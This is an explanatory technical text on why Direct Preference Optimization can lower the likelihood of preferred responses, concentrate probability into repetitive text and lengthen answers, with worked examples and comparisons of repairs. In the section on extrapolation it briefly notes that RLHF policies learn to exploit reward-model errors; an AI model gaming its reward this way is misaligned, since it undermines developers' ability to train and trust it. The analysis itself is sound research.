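Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens with two-number output vectors: (2, 1) for "No", (3, 0) for "Never" and (−2, 1) for "Yes". The first number roughly represents negation, and it is higher for "Never" than for "No". Subtracting the vector for "Never" from the vector for "No" therefore gives (−1, 1), which points away from negation. A full step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and of "Never" by 3, and raises the score of "Yes" by 3.

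| | Start | After half a step | After a full step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | (0.5, 2.5) | (0, 3) | (−0.5, 3.5) |
| Probability of "No" | 79% | 49% | 12% |
| Probability of "Never" | 11% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Probability of "Yes" | 11% | 49% | 88% |
| "No" relative to "Never" | 7 times | 20 times | 55 times |
| DPO loss (β = 0.1) | 0.693 | 0.644 | 0.598 |

The model now answers "Yes", even though the DPO loss has fallen at each step and "No" has become more likely relative to "Never".

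Razin and colleagues prove more generally that the more the output vectors of the two tokens overlap, the harder training pushes the preferred token down. The tokens that gain most are those best aligned with the difference between the two vectors. In the models and token pairs they tested, the part of this difference at right angles to the preferred token's vector was larger than the part along it, so most of the movement was in directions unrelated to the preferred token.

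Real training also adjusts the output vectors, which pushes the preferred token's probability up. If the hidden state h stays fixed and only the output vectors change, that probability never falls. Razin and colleagues argue from this result that displacement isn't fully due to the squeezing effect, in which lowering a rejected response's probability raises the probability of whatever is already likely.

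Other pairs in the dataset can further reduce the probability of the preferred answer. The hidden vectors of different prompts tend to point in similar directions, so an update for one prompt also affects the others. If "Sure" is the preferred answer to a second prompt, training on that prompt also raises the probability of "Sure" on the first, which may lower the probability of the first prompt's preferred answer.

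### Finding the pairs that cause it

A long response has a hidden vector at every position, and similarity between those vectors adds to the downward push. Razin and colleagues turned this into a number they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. Let H(w) be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces just before each token of the preferred response, and H(l) the same sum for the rejected response. Then

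CHES = H(w) · H(l) − H(w) · H(w)

A higher score means the responses are more similar and, according to the theory, that the preferred response's probability will fall further. Computing the score takes one pass of the model over the data, with no training.

The derivation uses a rough approximation. In the exact expression, each pair of positions has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. The score replaces every coefficient with 1, although on average only just over 69% of them were positive. The theory also treats each hidden vector as a free parameter, which ignores how a real network computes it, and describes only the direction of change at a given moment. Because of these simplifications, the evidence for the score is mainly how well it predicts.

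To test this, Razin and colleagues ranked pairs from the UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm datasets by CHES score. They took groups of 512 pairs from the bottom of the ranking, the top, and around the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and trained a separate model on each group. On UltraFeedback, the ranking matched the order of the results exactly. The probability of preferred responses rose in the lowest-scoring groups, then fell by larger amounts as the groups' scores increased.

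Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict displacement in the same test. The preferred responses gained probability in almost every group, although earlier work had suggested that pairs with a small edit distance cause displacement. The similarity of the two final hidden vectors didn't predict displacement either.

Response length may explain part of this test's result. Suppose every position in both responses has the same hidden vector, h. If the preferred response has 10 tokens and the rejected one has 20, the score is 200 − 100 = 100 times the squared norm of h. With the lengths swapped, it is 200 − 400 = −200 times the squared norm. Real hidden vectors are similar enough for length to matter. In Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, more than 99% of the dot products were positive, and the rejected response was often the longer one in high-scoring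 pairs. Neither of the two alternative measures would show how much of the prediction comes from length alone. For the refusal data, Razin and colleagues used a version of the score that replaces the sums with averages, which makes it zero in both examples.

### Supporting the preferred response or removing the pair

Arka Pal and colleagues had already reported falling likelihoods in February 2024. They proposed a remedy called DPO-Positive, which subtracts a penalty from the margin when the preferred response drops below its starting probability:

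penalty = βλ · max(0, log(ref(w)/π(w)))

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Halving the probabilities of both responses lowers the DPO-Positive margin by 0.69βλ but leaves the ordinary DPO margin unchanged. Several other groups instead added a supervised term, −λ log π(w), which increases the loss when the model gives the preferred response a low probability. Razin and colleagues show that both changes add an upward push on the preferred response's probability.

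Pal's group and others had also seen DPO lower scores on mathematics and reasoning. Displacement is especially dangerous in these tasks because few responses are correct, so probability that leaves a correct answer is likely to go to a wrong one. Refusals seemed safer because a model can decline a request in many ways.

Razin and colleagues compared the supervised term with filtering the data to keep only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores. Both methods prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Filtering removes the pairs that cause the drop, while the supervised term raises the probability of particular refusals but leaves those pairs in the training data.

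Filtering that kept up to 15% of the pairs also worked, but when more were kept, the refusal rate fell again. As expected, most of the discarded pairs had two refusals or two compliant answers. For refusals, a developer could probably get much of the benefit by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. The score would be more useful where responses have no labels like these, but Razin and colleagues leave open whether it helps with general instruction-following. They also don't claim that DPO usually does this kind of damage, since many developers have used it successfully.

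### The argument that likelihoods should fall

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argue that a fall in the likelihood of preferred responses is to be expected. They start from an identity. Take the implicit reward, β log(π(y)/ref(y)), and average it over responses that the reference model would write. The result is

−β · KL(ref, π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average is zero before training and becomes negative once the policy differs from the reference model.

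The identity holds for any training method, but it covers everything the reference model might write, not just the preferred responses. In the three-response example from the first section, one policy raised the probability of the preferred response A from 0.50 to 0.85. With β = 1, that policy's average implicit reward over the reference model's outputs is still −0.34, even though A became more likely.

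To extend their argument to the preferred responses, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also assume that developers have already fine-tuned the reference model on those responses, as the original DPO recipe recommends. If that fine-tuning worked perfectly, the preferred responses would look like samples from the reference model, and the identity would apply to them. Their average log-probability would already be at its maximum, so any later change could only lower it.

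Their experiment fits this account. They trained Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. When they fine-tuned it before DPO, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected summaries both fell while the margin between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, the average reward showed little trend, and the preferred summaries' rewards stayed above zero.

Some later accounts overstate this conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) says the argument shows that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the preferred response. In the original argument, this depends on the fine-tuning, and real fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect fit, so preferred responses can still become more likely. Fine-tuning is also not the only cause, since the one-token experiments produced displacement without it. The likelihood of preferred responses can fall in online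 runs too.

The argument partly explains the refusal experiment. If the model always refuses a prompt and the winner of each pair is chosen at random, the preferred refusals are ordinary samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability can't rise, whatever the training method. Some fall on such prompts is therefore unavoidable and no cause for alarm. But that probability could have moved to other refusals, and the identity doesn't explain why it would go to compliant answers. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues also warn that DPO lowers the likelihood of all the data in favour of "extrapolated responses", which could cause overfitting.

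A drop in the likelihood of the preferred responses is not a reliable sign on its own that a model refuses less often. The likelihood can fall by a factor of 30 while the model still answers yes, as happened with Llama, and it has to fall on some prompts even if the model still refuses everything it refused before. Measuring refusals requires generating responses and counting how many are refusals.

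### Repairs from 2025 and 2026

Later repairs change different parts of the method. The smallest change is DPO-Shift, which Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, obtain by multiplying the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f slightly below 1:

margin = β log(π(w)/ref(w)) − f · β log(π(l)/ref(l))

When two responses are similar, making one less likely also makes the other less likely, so reducing the rejected response's probability less aggressively helps preserve the preferred one's. After one training step, the preferred response's log-probability differs from its value under DPO by an amount proportional to (1 − f) times the overlap between the two responses' gradients. On UltraFeedback with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, this overlap was positive for 71.4% of pairs. For the rest, the weaker push on the rejected response would make the preferred response less likely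 than under DPO.

The drawback is a smaller margin, and Yang, Jiang and colleagues recommend keeping f close to 1. They report that models trained this way can beat DPO on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, and consistently won a separate win-rate test. Their examples of overly similar pairs include "Female." against "Female.". If the two strings are identical, though, the pair can't cause displacement under DPO, because raising the probability of one and lowering the probability of the other cancel out.

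*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) changes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. It shows that the DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. The KL penalty sums t log t over responses, weighted by ref(y), where t = π(y)/ref(y), and t log t is lowest when t is about 0.37, not 1. If the penalty covers every response, they can't all shrink to 37% of their starting probability, because the total has to stay at one. If it covers only the data, every response in the data can shrink that far, because the remaining probability can move to other responses without penalty. Under this second objective, every response in the data ends at about 37% of its starting probability or less, provided that some response outside the data has at least as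 high a reward.

This doesn't prove that DPO will end up there, since the ordinary optimum fits the same loss, but it does suggest choosing a penalty with its minimum at t = 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues use (log t)²/2 in a method they call SquaredPO. In effect it multiplies β by ref(y)/π(y), so the pull back towards the reference model doubles when a preferred response has lost half its probability. They prove that the condition on the minimum is necessary to prevent displacement, but not that it is sufficient. In their tests, preferred responses still lost probability, though less than under DPO. The difference was clearest over repeated passes through the data. Of the preferred responses whose probability fell in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three under DPO, against 4.21% under SquaredPO.

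*Reward Alignment Optimization* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward model to set a target probability for each response and trains the policy towards it, instead of training on the gap between paired responses. The difficulty is the normalizing constant Z, which DPO avoids by taking differences. The method handles Z through a relation between the constants of prompts that share a prefix. Li, Leng and colleagues report that it prevents the preferred response's probability from falling and consistently outperforms existing direct methods on several base models. However, it needs the separate reward model that DPO was designed to remove.

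Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, use DPO for most of the data but set aside pairs of similar responses, identified by their nearly equal likelihoods under the reference model. For each of these pairs, their method, ComPO, tries many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each change makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. It then combines the results into one update without computing a gradient of any loss, which makes it a zeroth-order method. In one check on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both log-probabilities moved slightly in the right direction, with the preferred response's rising from −46.76 to −46.73 and the rejected one's falling from −47.41 to −47.52.

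The table compares ordinary DPO with SquaredPO and ComPO on generated text. The SquaredPO rows give win rates for summaries of Reddit posts, measured against the model before DPO. The ComPO rows give length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and raw win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts.

| Repair | Starting model | Test | DPO | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SquaredPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries, one pass | 51.8% | 50.8% |
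| SquaredPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries, two passes | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| SquaredPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Summaries, four passes | 34.7% | 51.0% |
| ComPO | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 32.6% | 35.8% |
| ComPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 24.1% | 26.2% |
| ComPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| ComPO | Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | 15.3% | 16.2% |
| ComPO | Gemma-3-4B-it | AlpacaEval 2 | 38.3% | 40.0% |

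SquaredPO prevents the damage from long training, but it barely improves on the starting model, and stopping DPO after one pass does about as well. After one pass, the two methods' AlpacaEval 2 scores were also close, at 29.2% for SquaredPO and 29.6% for DPO. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for their own method, so tuning may improve SquaredPO's results.

ComPO's gains are more consistent, apart from the Arena-Hard result, which Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest may reflect shorter answers. It is less clear that the gains come from preventing displacement. Leaving the similar pairs out of DPO made little difference by itself, as Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 32.9% without them and 32.6% with them. Chen, Chen and colleagues also applied ComPO to a Mistral model that had already trained on every pair with DPO. It scored 27.0%, compared with 27.1% for one that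 had skipped the similar pairs. If displacement from those pairs had done much harm, the model that skipped them should have had a clearer lead.

These benchmarks also consist mostly of ordinary requests, where Razin and colleagues expect displacement to be benign in many cases. A model could do well on them and still refuse less often than before, so they can't show whether a repair would have prevented the fall in refusals from 74.4% to 33.4%.

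## How pushing down a rejected answer produces repetitive text

In the refusal experiment, probability moved from the preferred answers to answers with the opposite meaning. It can also move to whatever the model was already most likely to write. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this second shift the squeezing effect and trace it to the half of the DPO update that pushes the rejected response down. They suggest it explains why models trained with DPO for too long sometimes repeat the same phrases.

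### Where the freed probability goes

Suppose a model has four possible next tokens: A with a probability of 60%, B with 25%, C with 14% and D with 1%. The rejected response has D at this position, so training pushes D down. A gradient step of size s that lowers the log-probability of D changes the scores behind these probabilities as follows, where p is a token's current probability:

score of D falls by s · (1 − p(D))

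score of any other token i rises by s · p(i)

The squeezing comes from the second line, which gives the most likely token the largest boost. The table shows the result for s = 1, and the result if the rejected token is A instead. Real updates are much smaller, but training makes thousands of them.

| Token | Start | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69.2% | 45.0% |
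| B | 25% | 20.3% | 35.9% |
| C | 14% | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| D | 1% | 0.2% | 1.1% |

When training pushes D down, D loses 0.8 percentage points but A gains 9.2. The other 8.4 points come from B and C, which were not in the training pair. If only D's score had changed, A would have ended at 60.4%.

Ren (2025) explains this intuitively in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Training can make D less likely by lowering its score or by raising the other scores, which shrinks D's share of the total. Raising the score of the most likely token increases the total most, so the gradient favours that token.

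Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a single token choice where only the output layer is trained, the rejected token always loses probability and the most likely of the other tokens always gains it. The effect on the rest depends on the starting distribution. If all tokens start out equally likely, every token except the rejected one gains the same amount, but if one token dominates, nearly all the others lose probability.

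The effect is stronger when the rejected token is already unlikely. DPO works with log-probabilities, so reducing D from 1% to 0.24% counts as much as reducing A from 60% to 14%. DPO therefore pushes D down at close to full strength even though this frees very little probability, whereas pushing down A frees a lot and every alternative gains.

Fixed datasets often contain rejected responses that people or other models wrote, and the model in training may assign low probability to many of their tokens. Its own samples consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, so rejecting them is closer to the case in the last column of the table. Ren and Sutherland think this partly explains why training on fresh samples tends to work better.

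### Why the preferred response does not cancel the push

DPO also pushes the preferred response up, which should counteract the squeezing. When both pushes apply at the same position, they cancel for every other token. If the preferred response has C where the rejected one has D, a step of s = 1 raises C's score by 1, lowers D's by 1 and leaves those of A and B unchanged. C's probability rises from 14% to 31%, and A's falls to 49%. Razin and colleagues base their objection that squeezing doesn't fully explain displacement on this case.

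Ren argues that the two pushes apply at the same position only until the responses diverge. After that, the two responses' tokens follow different text, so the push down on a rejected token no longer has a matching push up on a preferred one. The thesis also argues that the pushes add up differently over many examples, because upward pushes raise a different token each time, while downward pushes keep raising whichever token is already most likely.

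A small simulation supports this. Ren trained a model with a vocabulary of 16 tokens to predict each token from the one before it, using random sequences as both preferred and rejected examples. Training on the preferred sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding rejected sequences of the same length made them more peaked, although neither set contained any pattern to learn.

### What happened to the likelihoods during DPO

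To look for squeezing in language models, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, and for 500 of the training prompts they tracked how likely the model found several kinds of response:

- the preferred and rejected responses themselves
- ChatGPT's rewrites of each, some keeping the meaning and some keeping only the format
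- preferred responses to other prompts
- unrelated English sentences and scrambled words

During DPO, the preferred responses gained probability at first and then lost it. Rewrites of the preferred responses lost probability faster, and the rejected responses lost it faster still. The unrelated sentences and scrambled words also lost probability, although they appeared in no training pair. In runs with supervised training followed by DPO at the same learning rate, most responses lost probability much faster once DPO began. This later drop was steeper after longer supervised training. The theory predicts this because longer supervised training makes the model's predictions more peaked.

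The missing probability had gone to the most likely tokens. Ren and Sutherland added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position in a preferred response, given the preceding text. Over eight passes through the data, the total rose from −113 to −63. For a response of 100 tokens, the top token's typical probability would have risen from 32% to 53%. The thesis reports a similar rise when the preceding text was random words, so the effect extended to contexts unlike the training data.

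### From peaked predictions to repeated phrases

These top tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, since the model predicts each one from the preferred response's text up to that point. Showing that squeezing causes repetition therefore requires a further argument.

Greedy decoding often gets stuck in loops, because once a phrase has appeared twice, the most likely continuation may be the same phrase again. Random sampling can escape a loop by picking a less likely token. If a model is repeating a ten-token phrase and each token has a probability of 80%, sampling completes another repetition 11% of the time. At 98% per token, it does so 82% of the time. Squeezing raises the probability of the most likely token, so it makes random sampling behave more like greedy decoding.

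Greedy decoding should change less, since squeezing raises the probability of the token that was already most likely. But all positions share the same network, so boosting a common token in one context can also boost it in others, where it may become more likely than a better choice. Ren argues that probability drifts towards frequent tokens in this way and that the model then gets trapped in frequent phrases. In one sample from the thesis, the model thanks the user over and over. In another, advice about calf exercises turns into a long run of questions beginning "What if it makes you".

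This evidence is suggestive, but neither the paper nor the thesis reports how often repetition occurred before and after DPO. The experiments measure the rise in the top tokens' probability well, but only the argument above and a few samples link that rise to repetition.

### Training on both responses first

If squeezing is worst for improbable rejected responses, making those responses more probable before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland tested this with Qwen1.5-1.8B on HH-RLHF. Supervised training before DPO usually uses only the preferred responses. They trained on both the preferred and rejected responses, then ran DPO unchanged.

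The likelihoods changed as predicted. The log-probability of the top tokens dropped when DPO began, because the rejected responses were now among the model's most likely outputs. It also stayed lower than with the usual recipe, and other responses lost probability more slowly. The table shows how often two judge models preferred the new version's answers to the usual recipe's on about 1,000 test prompts.

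| Passes of DPO | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

Before DPO, training on rejected responses made the answers slightly worse. After DPO, both judges preferred the new version, though by different margins. The comparison left out degenerate responses, so these win rates don't show whether the remedy reduces repetition. Ren and Sutherland report separately that repetition was less common with the remedy, but they give no count.

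In the thesis, Ren also warns that a rejected response may be harmful as well as slightly worse, and that DPO might not fully undo the effect of having trained the model to write it. Ren suggests training on a variety of acceptable alternatives instead.

### Weakening the push on unlikely responses

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) keeps the supervised stage unchanged and weakens the downward push on a rejected response once that response has become unlikely. Mouiche and Bahi distinguish three problems: absolute drift, where the preferred and rejected responses both lose probability while the margin between them grows; squeezing, where probability concentrates on the most likely tokens; and valley collapse, where responses that were already improbable become much less probable.

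All three appeared when they trained Pythia-410M on HH-RLHF. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90, which makes a typical one about 150,000 times less likely, and that of the rejected responses fell by 26.35. The log-probability of the top tokens rose by 5.85. The model is very small, with 410 million parameters, and these numbers don't carry over directly to larger ones.

Their method, Gate-DPO, multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by a gate between 0 and 1:

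margin = β log(π(w)/ref(w)) − g · β log(π(l)/ref(l))

g = σ(50 · (m − 0.10))

Here m is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in the rejected response. When m is 20%, the gate is 0.99 and training is almost the same as ordinary DPO. At 10% the gate is 0.5, and at 2% it is about 0.02. DPO-Shift, from the previous section, has a similar formula but uses the same factor for every pair. The table gives the changes in log-probability on Pythia-410M. It includes results for Cal-DPO, a variant that steers implicit rewards towards fixed targets.

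| Method | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| Supervised training on both, then DPO | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Ren and Sutherland's remedy did not help the preferred responses here, though it reduced the damage to unrelated ones. This suggests that starting with more probable rejected responses only delays the problem, since DPO can still push them down as far as before. The result doesn't contradict Ren and Sutherland's win rates, which came from a different model and measured generated answers.

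IPO and Cal-DPO removed most of the fall without using the likelihood of the rejected response. Both give training a target to stop at, so much of the damage probably comes from letting the margin grow without limit. The gate also keeps the margin smaller, so DPO keeps pushing the preferred response up for longer, and the gate's gains may come partly from this stronger upward push.

The problem varies a lot between models. On HH-RLHF, ordinary DPO lowered the preferred responses' log-probability by 6.24 on Qwen1.5-7B but by only 0.06 on LLaMA-7B, and on UltraFeedback it raised that log-probability by 1.13 on LLaMA-7B. The evidence on generated text is limited. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 preferred the gated models in all 32 comparisons, with win rates of 52% to 68.7%, but these used only 30 prompts, and a 52% win rate on so few prompts could easily be chance.

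*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports gains from a similar weight on a much larger model, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which takes images as well as text. On MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, the model scored 70.2% before training, 71.1% after DPO and 74.6% with the paper's method. On a second test, MMBench, DPO left the score at 84.9%, while the paper's method raised it to 89.6%. The method also changes the supervised stage and favours using rejected responses generated by the model itself, so these comparisons with DPO don't isolate the weight's effect. Both tests also measure accuracy, which could improve for reasons unrelated to repetition.

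### When the push helps

Supervised training on preferred responses alone would avoid squeezing, but it also has side effects. Ren and Sutherland found that this training initially made rejected responses more likely too, because they resemble the preferred ones. It also steadily raised the probability of answering one training question with the preferred answer to another, which they suggest may cause some hallucinations. DPO, meanwhile, improved the generated text. After four passes with the usual recipe, and with degenerate responses again left out, the judges preferred the Qwen model's answers to those from supervised training alone 67% and 64% of the time.

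Wang, Wang and colleagues examine the two halves of the DPO update separately in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (first posted in December 2025 and revised in 2026). They trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B on UltraFeedback and collected each fully trained model's greedy answers to prompts outside the training set. They then computed, at earlier checkpoints, whether each half of the update would make those answers more or less likely.

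For Pythia on prompts similar to the training data, the upward push on preferred responses accounted for most of the change in the model, and the downward push on rejected responses had no clear separate effect. On helpfulness prompts from HH-RLHF, the upward push at first moved the model towards its final answers while the downward push held it back, much as a regularizer would. Later in training, the downward push moved the model towards those answers and the upward push worked against it. Qwen showed a similar reversal on prompts from outside its training data. Wang and colleagues suggest that the downward push may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised training.

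That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports. Moving towards the final answers shows what shaped them, not whether they are good. If a model ended up repeating itself, a push that caused the repetition would also score well. Wang and colleagues say that the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar prompts doesn't by itself indicate better or worse performance.

Their results limit what the four-token calculation can explain. When they trained Llama models only to make certain answers less likely, this consistently moved the models towards their final answers, as the squeezing account would predict. Within DPO, the same downward push had different effects at different times, so they warn against using a single update to explain a whole training run.

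The two accounts are compatible if squeezing moves probability towards whatever output is already most likely. On a new prompt, that may be a sensible answer, and making it more likely is an improvement. But when the model is already repeating a phrase, the most likely output is the next word of that phrase, so squeezing makes further repetition more likely.

The data affect which of these is more common, because rejecting a likely mistake frees probability for alternatives, while rejecting an improbable text mostly makes the most likely output even likelier. The stage of training also matters, because a rejected response that starts as a likely mistake eventually becomes improbable. DPO's weight, σ(−margin), falls slowly as this happens. With β = 0.1, the 14.45-point gap that opened up on Pythia-410M would only reduce the weight from 0.5 to 0.19. DPO would still push down rejected responses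 at more than a third of its initial strength after they had become hundreds of billions of times less likely.

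## Answers twice as long as the training examples

DPO-trained models tend to write longer answers even when they don't repeat themselves. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF dialogues and on Reddit summaries, with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. They sampled 256 answers from each model, and on average these were about twice as long as the answers in the training pairs. A smaller β, which allows more drift from the reference model, gave longer answers.

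One user asked whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The model answered "No" before DPO, but afterward it wrote a paragraph that wandered from driver's manuals to plastic packaging.

### From a gap of four tokens to a doubling

The preferred answers in the training data are only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In the dialogue data, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For the summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. A model that copied the preferred answers perfectly would therefore write only 5% to 8% more than one that copied the rejected answers.

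DPO doesn't copy, though, and its objective can magnify a small bias. Suppose the labellers' reward rises by a small fixed amount a for each token, and the lengths of possible answers to a prompt follow a bell curve with standard deviation s. Preferred answers will then be longer than rejected ones by about a·s² tokens, and the ideal policy's answers will be longer than the reference model's by a·s²/β. In other words,

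extra length = gap between preferred and rejected answers / β

At β = 1 the dialogue data would add only four tokens. At β = 0.1 they would add 39 and the summary data 27, making the answers roughly one and a half times as long as the preferred ones. So the gap in the data is far too small to explain the growth by itself, but with a small β it could in theory cause much of it. The length penalty that Park and colleagues tried gives a way to check this.

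### The length penalty

Park and colleagues subtract a cost of α per token from the reward in the original objective. Writing |y| for the number of tokens in a response, the aim is now to maximize

average of (r(y) − α|y|) − β · KL(π, ref)

The derivation of DPO goes through as before, with r(y) − α|y| in place of r(y). Solving the optimum for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(best(y)/ref(y)) + α|y| + β log Z

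The labellers still choose according to r, so this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the term with Z cancels:

margin = β log(π(w)/ref(w)) − β log(π(l)/ref(l)) + α(|w| − |l|)

The penalty has a plus sign because length already accounts for part of the labellers' choice, which leaves less for the policy's probabilities to account for. With α = 0.01, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a margin of 1, and its weight in training is 0.27 instead of 0.5. If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.73.

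With α = 0.01 for dialogue and 0.05 for summaries, the models wrote answers only slightly longer than before DPO. By the calculation above, the length gap in the dialogue data corresponds to a reward of about 0.0007 per token, and the penalty was 14 times as large. For the summaries, the penalty was about three times as large as the corresponding reward. These figures are rough because they use the spread of lengths across all prompts, but penalties of this size should have made the answers shorter than the starting model's. The slight growth therefore suggests that the labels were not the only cause of the added length.

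The effect on quality depends on the comparison. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on dialogue and slightly lowered it on summaries, and Park and colleagues consider neither change significant. They found larger gains, close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries, when they compared penalized runs at a small β with ordinary runs at β = 0.5 whose answers were equally long. A model trained at β = 0.5 stays close to the reference model in every respect, which keeps its answers short but also means it learns less about quality. The gains show that a model can move far from its reference without becoming wordy, but they don't show that the penalty beats ordinary DPO at the same β.

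Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) interpret the same results more harshly in *Reward Bias Substitution*. On summaries at β = 0.05, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%, which they estimate is a significant drop. But a judge that favours long answers would exaggerate the drop.

### What the sum over tokens does

The way DPO scores a response may be one cause of the extra push toward longer answers. The implicit reward is a sum with one term per token, so small changes add up over a long answer. With β = 0.1, raising each token's log-probability by 0.02 adds 0.1 to the reward for a 50-token answer and 0.4 for a 200-token answer.

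If the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 50, making every token in both more likely by that same 0.02 raises the margin by 0.3, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the lengths are swapped, the same change lowers the margin by 0.3. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes these as overestimated and underestimated rewards, and argues that they lead DPO to favour long, plausible answers over short, sound ones.

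A model can make nearly every token of a long answer more likely by stopping less often. Suppose it ends its answer with probability 1/80 at each token, for an average length of 80 tokens. Halving that probability doubles the average length but adds only 0.006 to the log-probability of each token that continues the answer. With β = 0.1 and the dialogue data's gap of 3.9 tokens, this raises the average margin by 0.0025 and lowers the loss from 0.693 by only about 0.001.

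DPO sums the log-probabilities of the tokens because its derivation needs the log-probability of the whole response. The sum mainly magnifies a length bias already in the labels. If preferred answers were longer in half the pairs and shorter by the same amounts in the other half, the gains and losses from a uniform change in token log-probabilities would cancel at the start of training.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a proof that DPO is sensitive to length. They differentiate the loss with respect to the two likelihoods and compare the sizes of the results:

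|∂loss/∂π(w)| / |∂loss/∂π(l)| = π(l)/π(w)

A longer response usually has a lower likelihood, so by this measure the loss is more sensitive to it. Liu and colleagues conclude that DPO mostly promotes the preferred response when it is longer. When the rejected response is longer, DPO mostly suppresses it, which doesn't necessarily make the shorter preferred response more likely.

The formula is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion. Training changes the likelihoods only through the network's weights, and a weight change affects each likelihood in proportion to that likelihood. This cancels the ratio and leaves the equal and opposite pushes on the two log-likelihoods described in the first section. Without this cancellation, a pair with likelihoods of 10⁻⁸⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ would push on one response 10⁶⁰ times as hard as on the other. The asymmetry comes from length, because a longer response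 contributes more terms to the sum.

Lu and colleagues have more direct evidence that the sum matters. They trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on each of two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The preferred answer was always longer in the first set and always shorter in the second. Before training, the model averaged 49.7% on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following. DPO raised this to 51.0% with the first set and lowered it to 40.6% with the second. Accuracy on an instruction-following test fell from 37% to 6% with the second set. When they trained on that set again but scored the same number of tokens from both answers in each pair, the average was 49.7%. The labels were the same in both runs, so the scoring caused the drop. However, the benchmarks measure accuracy and don't show how long the answers became.

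### Extrapolation beyond the training pairs

Another explanation, from Park and colleagues, is that DPO learns an implicit reward that is roughly neutral about length within the training data but extrapolates badly outside it. For models trained with β = 0.1, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's own responses, but length explained 30–46% of the variance in reward on answers the models had generated. They compare this with RLHF, where a reward model has to score text unlike its training data and the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors.

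Some of that correlation would appear in any model that has moved away from its reference. On a model's own samples, the average change in log-probability per token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so implicit reward tends to increase with length. On the reference model's text, it tends to decrease with length, consistent with the earlier argument that likelihoods should fall. The penalty didn't remove the correlation. Lamparth and colleagues found that in 11 of 12 penalized settings, length still explained 19–37% of the variance, although the answers were shorter.

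The implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so it measures how the policy has changed but doesn't explain why. Extrapolation is still plausible because the answers grew far longer than those in the data, but the correlation is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

### Biased judges and early convergence

Length-controlled win rates correct for a bias that can be very strong. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in the answers. If the judge also labels the training pairs, as GPT-4 did for UltraFeedback, its preference for longer answers biases those labels too.

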